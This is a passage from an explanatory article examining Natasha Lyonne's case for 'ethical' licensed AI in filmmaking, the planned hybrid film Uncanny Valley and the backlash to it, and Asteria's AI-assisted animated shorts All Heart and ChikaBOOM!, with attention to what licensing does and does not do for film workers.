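Lyonne says she is "deeply concerned" about film workers in general. Hinchliffe quotes her naming IATSE, the union for film crews, and the Teamsters, who represent Hollywood's drivers. Licensing does the least for these workers. Studios already pay part of what they earn from reusing films into the crews' health and pension plans, and unions could bargain for a similar share of the income from AI licences. Lyonne doesn't seem to have proposed this, and it is the biggest gap between what she wants for workers and the remedy she promotes. Scraping,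 however, would leave unions with no licence income to bargain over.

### A Dogme 95 for AI

Lyonne wants independent filmmakers to use AI to depend less on studios, under rules that artists have agreed on. Her model is Dogme 95, whose founders, Lars von Trier and Thomas Vinterberg, drew up ten rules in 1995, including requirements to shoot on location with a handheld camera and bans on special lighting and optical effects. A strict Dogme director could not have used generative video, but Lyonne seems to admire that the filmmakers set limits for themselves before the industry did it for them.

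She hasn't said what her rules would be, and they would be harder to enforce than the Danish Dogme rules. Dogme relied heavily on honesty, and Vinterberg confessed to covering a window during one shot of his film *Festen*. But viewers can at least see whether a camera is handheld, while nobody can tell from watching a film whether the AI model used to make it was trained on licensed footage.

The main objection to her larger hope is that studios may gain more from cheap tools than independents do. Burns described to New York Magazine a ten-second shot of 10,000 soldiers on a snowy hillside. Filming it in the Himalayas would take three days and cost millions, but he thought Runway could produce it for $10,000. In a note on the article, Longreads wrote that what benefits the distributor "punishes the creator".

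Lyonne could reply that studios could always afford the soldiers and independents never could, so independents gain something new. That is true of making the film. But studios and streaming services control much of the marketing and distribution, and AI doesn't obviously weaken that control. If thousands more people can make an epic, it becomes harder to find an audience for any one of them, and a large marketing budget becomes more valuable.

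Independence also depends on who controls the tool. When Lyonne once asked the director David Lynch what he thought of AI, he picked up a pencil and told her that everyone has access to one, and what matters is how you use it. But the company behind an AI tool, unlike a pencil maker, can take it back. When Moonvalley closed Marey to the public, the small filmmakers Lyonne had in mind lost access while studios kept it. Nobody can withdraw an open model that runs on a filmmaker's own computer, but several of the popular ones were trained on scraped images. For now, independent filmmakers may have to choose between a tool they can keep and one that meets Lyonne's standard of consent.

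### Concerns beyond film

By October 2025 Lyonne's worries had spread well beyond Hollywood. At TIME's dinner for its list of influential people in AI, she told technology leaders that society had submitted to "a full surveillance state", done away with copyright law and "agreed to data theft for illusory convenience". According to TheWrap, she thought the worst part was "irresponsible data farming in our working class communities", which she called a danger to the environment and society. She was probably referring to data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. They use a lot of electricity and often water, and can bring neighbours noise and higher bills, though some towns welcome the tax revenue.

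She said in the same speech that she was "deeply proud" of the licensed model, but licensing doesn't address most of these problems. Marey needed data centres too, and a company can pay for all of its footage and still sell its system for surveillance. Lyonne asked the audience to "responsibly reassess" regulation, but in the reported parts of the speech she didn't name a law she wanted. The later rulings show that her line about copyright was wrong.

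At the Fortune conference that December, she complained more specifically about cost-cutting, asking why AI development was focused on replacing screenwriters when AI could be used to find ways to deal with plastic in the oceans. This is unfair as a description of AI in general, since researchers also use it in science and medicine, but it better describes why film studios want it.

The same month, a group of film and media professionals launched the Creators Coalition on AI with more than 500 signatories. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) names Lyonne alongside two founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the director Daniel Kwan, so she was probably one of the 18 founding members too. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* reports that the coalition wants consent and fair pay for training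 data, protection for jobs and safeguards against deepfakes. These demands are the closest thing so far to the artists' rules Lyonne had asked for, and they cover jobs, which licensing alone does not. She seems to have said little or nothing about AI in public since then, even when Moonvalley stopped selling Marey.

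## How was Uncanny Valley meant to use AI, and why did it cause a backlash?

Lyonne planned to apply her principles in *Uncanny Valley*, her first feature film as a director. Asteria announced it in April 2025 as a "hybrid film" combining live action and AI, according to TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne’s Feature Directorial Debut Will Be a ‘Hybrid’ AI Movie*. Lyonne wrote the script with Brit Marling, co-creator of the mystery series *The OA*, and both planned to act in it. The film follows Mila, a teenage girl who loses her grip on reality when a popular augmented-reality game starts to glitch. Augmented reality lays computer images over a view of the real world. The title refers to the unease people feel when an artificial human is almost convincing.

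Lyonne and Marling planned to create the game's open world with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, using Marey (JoBlo's *Uncanny Valley*). The A.V. Club described Lanier's role slightly differently, as work on a program that blends game elements with live action. Lyonne told Marie Claire that the film was "a very personal human story" but also "a big action movie". Such films usually need big effects budgets, and Marling hoped AI would let filmmakers tell "high-concept stories" on budgets that left room for innovation.

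### How much of the film would AI make?

Over the next eight months, descriptions of AI's role ranged from a routine visual effect to the visuals for half the film. Film Stories' *Uncanny Valley* quoted Lyonne telling Deadline in April that it would be like using "a green screen or something like that". In May, Variety reported that the film would use AI "for things like set extensions", which add scenery beyond what the crew built or filmed, and Lyonne said it was not a "generative AI movie". New York Magazine reported in June that AI would produce visuals for the second half. In December, Gerut wrote that the film reportedly had no AI actors but would blend generative techniques with traditional filmmaking.

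These accounts could all be true. If Mila spends the second half inside the game, real actors could perform in a generated world, and someone might loosely call each shot a set extension. But readers would expect a few AI-generated skylines from Variety's account and most of an hour of AI imagery from New York Magazine's.

"Not a generative AI movie" is also an odd description of a film that was going to use a generative model. Film Stories suggested that Lyonne meant it wasn't like *The Woman With Red Hair*, a war drama made entirely with AI. The absence of AI actors still leaves open who or what would play the crowds and the game's characters. Lyonne may not have known yet, as she hadn't shot the film.

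The script, at least, seems to be the work of two people. Lyonne had tried using AI for screenwriting, without success.

### What people objected to

The Daily Dot's *I'd rather find out she was a Scientologist or something* reported that one Reddit user called the project an "AI slop film" and another would rather have learned that Lyonne was a Scientologist. A CinemaBlend writer gave the film the benefit of the doubt and thought its story naturally suited AI. Critics had several complaints, and using licensed data fully addresses only one of them.

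If Moonvalley described Marey's training data accurately, paying for the footage answers the complaint that AI companies steal their data. But *AI Bad*, an essay in the newsletter Aerial Shot that adds Lyonne to its list of villains, attacks programs that "rob instead of create" without mentioning that Marey's makers say they paid for their footage.

The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne addresses backlash to her AI "hybrid" movie* lists environmental destruction among the reasons that AI had become a "non-starter for many", and licensing does nothing about that. A single film made with AI might use more or less energy than a conventional production, because building sets and flying a crew to a location also use energy. Asteria doesn't seem to have published any figures.

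A licence doesn't make a film good, either. Aerial Shot raises the concern that cheap production will bring more films and worse ones, at a time when cinemas already have plenty of mediocre blockbusters. That can only be judged from finished work, and Lyonne had no finished feature to show in 2025.

The word "ethical" made the backlash worse. Asteria used it mainly to describe the training data, but people understandably took it to describe the whole project. According to Marie Claire's *The Art of Being Natasha Lyonne*, critics doubted that "ethical AI" could exist at all if its purpose was to replace someone's job. That assumes too much, since a tool can also do work that nobody would have been hired to do. But it is still the most serious objection to *Uncanny Valley*, and licensing can't answer it, because a model trained on licensed data can still replace someone's job.

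### Who would have painted the street?

Suppose Mila walks down a street where the buildings are growing. The crew builds the ground floors of three shops and films the actress in front of them. On a conventional production, a concept artist would design the rest of the street, digital artists would model or paint the upper floors and the skyline, and compositors would match the lighting and combine everything with the footage. Say this takes five people four weeks, or 20 weeks of paid work. With a video model, two artists might generate dozens of versions, choose one together with the production designer, and fix its mistakes in two weeks. That is four weeks of paid work, 16 fewer than on the conventional production.

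The figures are invented, but most of the saving in a case like this comes from wages. If the model was trained on licensed footage of streets, the owners of that footage received a fee. The artists who lost 16 weeks of work received nothing, and they would have lost the same amount of work to a model trained on scraped video. Licensing could make things worse for them, because a studio that had avoided AI for fear of lawsuits can now use it.

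Lyonne told Deadline that AI would let her "do a film at a greater scale". On a small budget, she might have cut the scene or never made the film rather than hire five people to extend the street. In that case, using AI would replace nobody, and making the film would create jobs. This is a good defence of using AI in an independent film that couldn't be made otherwise. It doesn't work for a film where the studio would have paid people to extend the street anyway, and Moonvalley was selling Marey to studios too.

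Her other assurances were weaker. She promised Deadline that the technology wouldn't "omit any department heads or production designers or cinematographers". In the example, the production designer keeps her job, but artists further down the credits lose work. The comparison with a green screen has a similar problem, because a green screen leaves a blank space that artists have to fill, while a video model can fill much of it for them.

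The actors' union also focused mostly on the risk to its own members. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, told New York Magazine, in a passage that Aerial Shot reproduces, that studios seemed to be using AI to improve editing, clean up sound and smooth over visual inconsistencies instead of replacing performers. He suggested that this restraint might be temporary. It was good news for actors in the meantime, but studios were still using AI for work that editors, sound crews and visual effects artists do.

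### Did people misread the headlines?

Lyonne answered her critics in her joint Variety interview with Rian Johnson, the creator of *Poker Face*. She said her use of AI was about "protecting artists and confronting this oncoming wave". She found it "comedic that people misunderstand headlines so readily" and blamed a "bizarro culture of not having reading comprehension". She also said it was scary to be the target of a backlash.

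The A.V. Club replied that it was unclear how generating set extensions would protect set designers, animators or production crews. It also pointed out that a "hybrid film" differs from one that uses AI only for "things like set extensions", and suggested that someone marketing the film explain the plan.

Lyonne was right that some people had missed the point about licensing. The Daily Dot, which was fairly sympathetic to her, reported that the AI would be trained on copyrighted material. Most licensed footage is copyrighted, but the article didn't mention that the material would be used with permission. Still, anyone who expected a lot of AI in the film had understood the announcement correctly, since Asteria itself had used the word "hybrid" and promised "cutting-edge AI technologies" and "a radical new cinematic experience".

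The phrase "protecting artists" is also too broad. A licence protects the people who own the training footage, and perhaps the people who made it. The artists who might have worked on *Uncanny Valley* would need different protection, such as a commitment to hire them, which Lyonne offered only for the heads of department.

### David Lynch and Rian Johnson

Lyonne's best-known defence of AI is that it is like a pencil, and what matters is how you use it. The argument came from her neighbour David Lynch. She told New York Magazine that they had spoken in 2024 and that he also expected everyone with a phone to use AI.

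Lynch died in January 2025, before she told the story, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But it is believable because it fits what he said in public. Far Out's *Natasha Lyonne reveals David Lynch was a supporter of AI* quotes one of his last interviews, with *Sight and Sound*, in which he called AI "fantastic" and said it could be an incredible tool for creativity. He also warned that it would cause a lot of misery if people cared only about the money. It is fair to say that Lynch was hopeful about AI as a tool, but the anecdote doesn't show that he approved of Asteria or had a view on training data or jobs.

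Comparing AI to a pencil isn't a good argument for Lyonne's position, because generative models, unlike pencils, are made from other people's work. If all that matters is how an artist uses the tool, then it doesn't matter whether the developers licensed their footage, and Marey is no more ethical than a model trained on scraped footage.

Aerial Shot found the story tasteless because Lyonne was using a beloved, recently dead director to promote her company's ethics when he could no longer object or explain what he had meant. That complaint is more reasonable than the essay's accusation that she put words in his mouth, which seems unfair given the *Sight and Sound* interview.

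In November 2025, Rian Johnson told The Hollywood Reporter that AI was "making everything worse in every single way". He could see why it made sense for saving money by not paying artists, but asked, "Is this where we want to be?" The A.V. Club's *Rian Johnson says AI makes "Everything worse in every conceivable way"* pointed out that he didn't criticise Lyonne.

Lyonne and Johnson both blame cost-cutting for the way the industry wants to use AI. But she thinks AI is coming to film whatever artists do, so they should help shape it, while Johnson still treats it as something people in film can refuse. If enough prominent directors refused, studios might well move more slowly, and a well-known actress with an AI studio makes refusal harder to organise. If studios would go ahead regardless, staying out leaves the decisions to executives. Johnson can also more easily refuse because his Netflix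 films have the budget to hire people to paint the street.

### What Asteria has made

By December 2025, Lyonne was an executive producer of two Asteria shorts that used generative AI, and she had a voice role in one of them. Fortune's report that she had not yet used AI in a film or show was true at most of films she wrote or directed herself.

The first was *All Heart*, a nine-minute animation about a grieving father. Its directors, Michael Govier and Will McCormack, had won an Oscar for an earlier short. Asteria trained a custom model on drawings by the illustrator Jimmy Thompson and used it to make more artwork in his style. It then used the same technology to help with keyframing, which sets the main poses in a movement, and in-betweening, which fills in the drawings between them. People in Los Angeles did the editing, compositing, music and sound.

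That is much more than the renderings and other details that Fortune mentioned. In *All Heart*, Bielec describes the custom models as LoRAs that "extend rather than replace the illustrator's vision", but he doesn't name the base model, so it is unclear whether that model was "clean". He may be right about Thompson, but in-betweening has traditionally been work for junior animators. The directors said that "the amount of time saved" let them complete more of their ideas. Neither they nor Asteria said how many animators a conventional version would have needed.

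Murphy called the look and story of *All Heart* powerful in *The Beats of All Heart*, an interview with the directors that did not discuss AI. The film qualified for the Oscars and Asteria campaigned for it, but it wasn't among the five nominees covered in Vague Visages' *Animated Short Films Review* (2026). There is no sign that AI was the reason, and most qualifying shorts are not nominated.

The other short, *ChikaBOOM!*, is a comedy about a young magician who lets a chaotic creature loose in New York. Lyonne voices the creature, and Tribeca Festival's *ChikaBOOM!* lists her as one of 16 executive producers, so we can infer little from that title about what she did behind the scenes. SMPTE's *ChickaBOOM* (2024) advertised a conference session on the short in October 2024 and described it as a research film about AI in animation. That was five months before Moonvalley launched Marey, so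 any generative work at that stage must have relied on other tools.

By September 2025 Asteria was describing the film as a mixture of hand-drawn animation, computer graphics and its own generative technology with Moonvalley. It had a Thai animation studio as a partner and two Oscar winners from *Black Panther*, the production designer Hannah Beachler and the costume designer Ruth E. Carter. Their involvement supports Lyonne's promise about department heads, but it is weaker evidence about the animators under them.

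Asteria had promised to debut its animated short *ChikaBOOM!* in autumn 2025, but it premiered at the Tribeca Festival in 2026. The AU Review's *ChikaBOOM!; heart, humour and striking visuals combine in inventive animated short* called the mixed animation its greatest asset, and Cinema Daily US's *Tribeca Festival Review* praised its "dazzling visuals". According to Motionographer's *Practice Makes Magic* (2026), the director, c. Craig Patterson, had fought to keep the artists' handiwork visible in every frame. So critics can like a film made partly with AI, which counts against the idea that such films are bound to be slop. But this was a nine-minute cartoon in which artists did much of the work by hand, and a live-action feature would be a much harder test.

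### Where the film stands

In December 2025 Lyonne told Deadline that *Uncanny Valley* was moving slowly because a team of artists was looking at every image and adjusting it. "When you're not generating in Midjourney, it takes longer," she said, referring to an AI image generator. Her remarks, which The A.V. Club quoted, are the best evidence that her way of using AI employs artists. They fit with Fortune's report only if the images were early designs and not shots for the finished film. They also make the savings less certain, since a team that checks every image costs money.

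"Clean" AI may not be the main cause of the delay. In the same answer, Lyonne said that her projects always take about five years and mentioned the "touch-and-go cycle of cast coming together with the budget", which also delays many films made without AI.

*Uncanny Valley* was still in pre-production at the time of the latest report on its status, The People's Movies' *Natasha Lyonne To Direct, Write And Produce Boxing Movie Bambo*. Lyonne was also set to write and direct *Bambo*, a drama about a Brooklyn boxing promoter in the 1980s, with production due to begin in summer 2026. Nobody seems to have reported since then that she has started filming *Uncanny Valley*, and it has no known release date.

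Asteria promised a film "powered by" Marey, but Moonvalley has since stopped selling the model to the public and merged into Reka. Asteria may still have access to it. If it doesn't, Lyonne will need another model and will have to explain where its training data came from.
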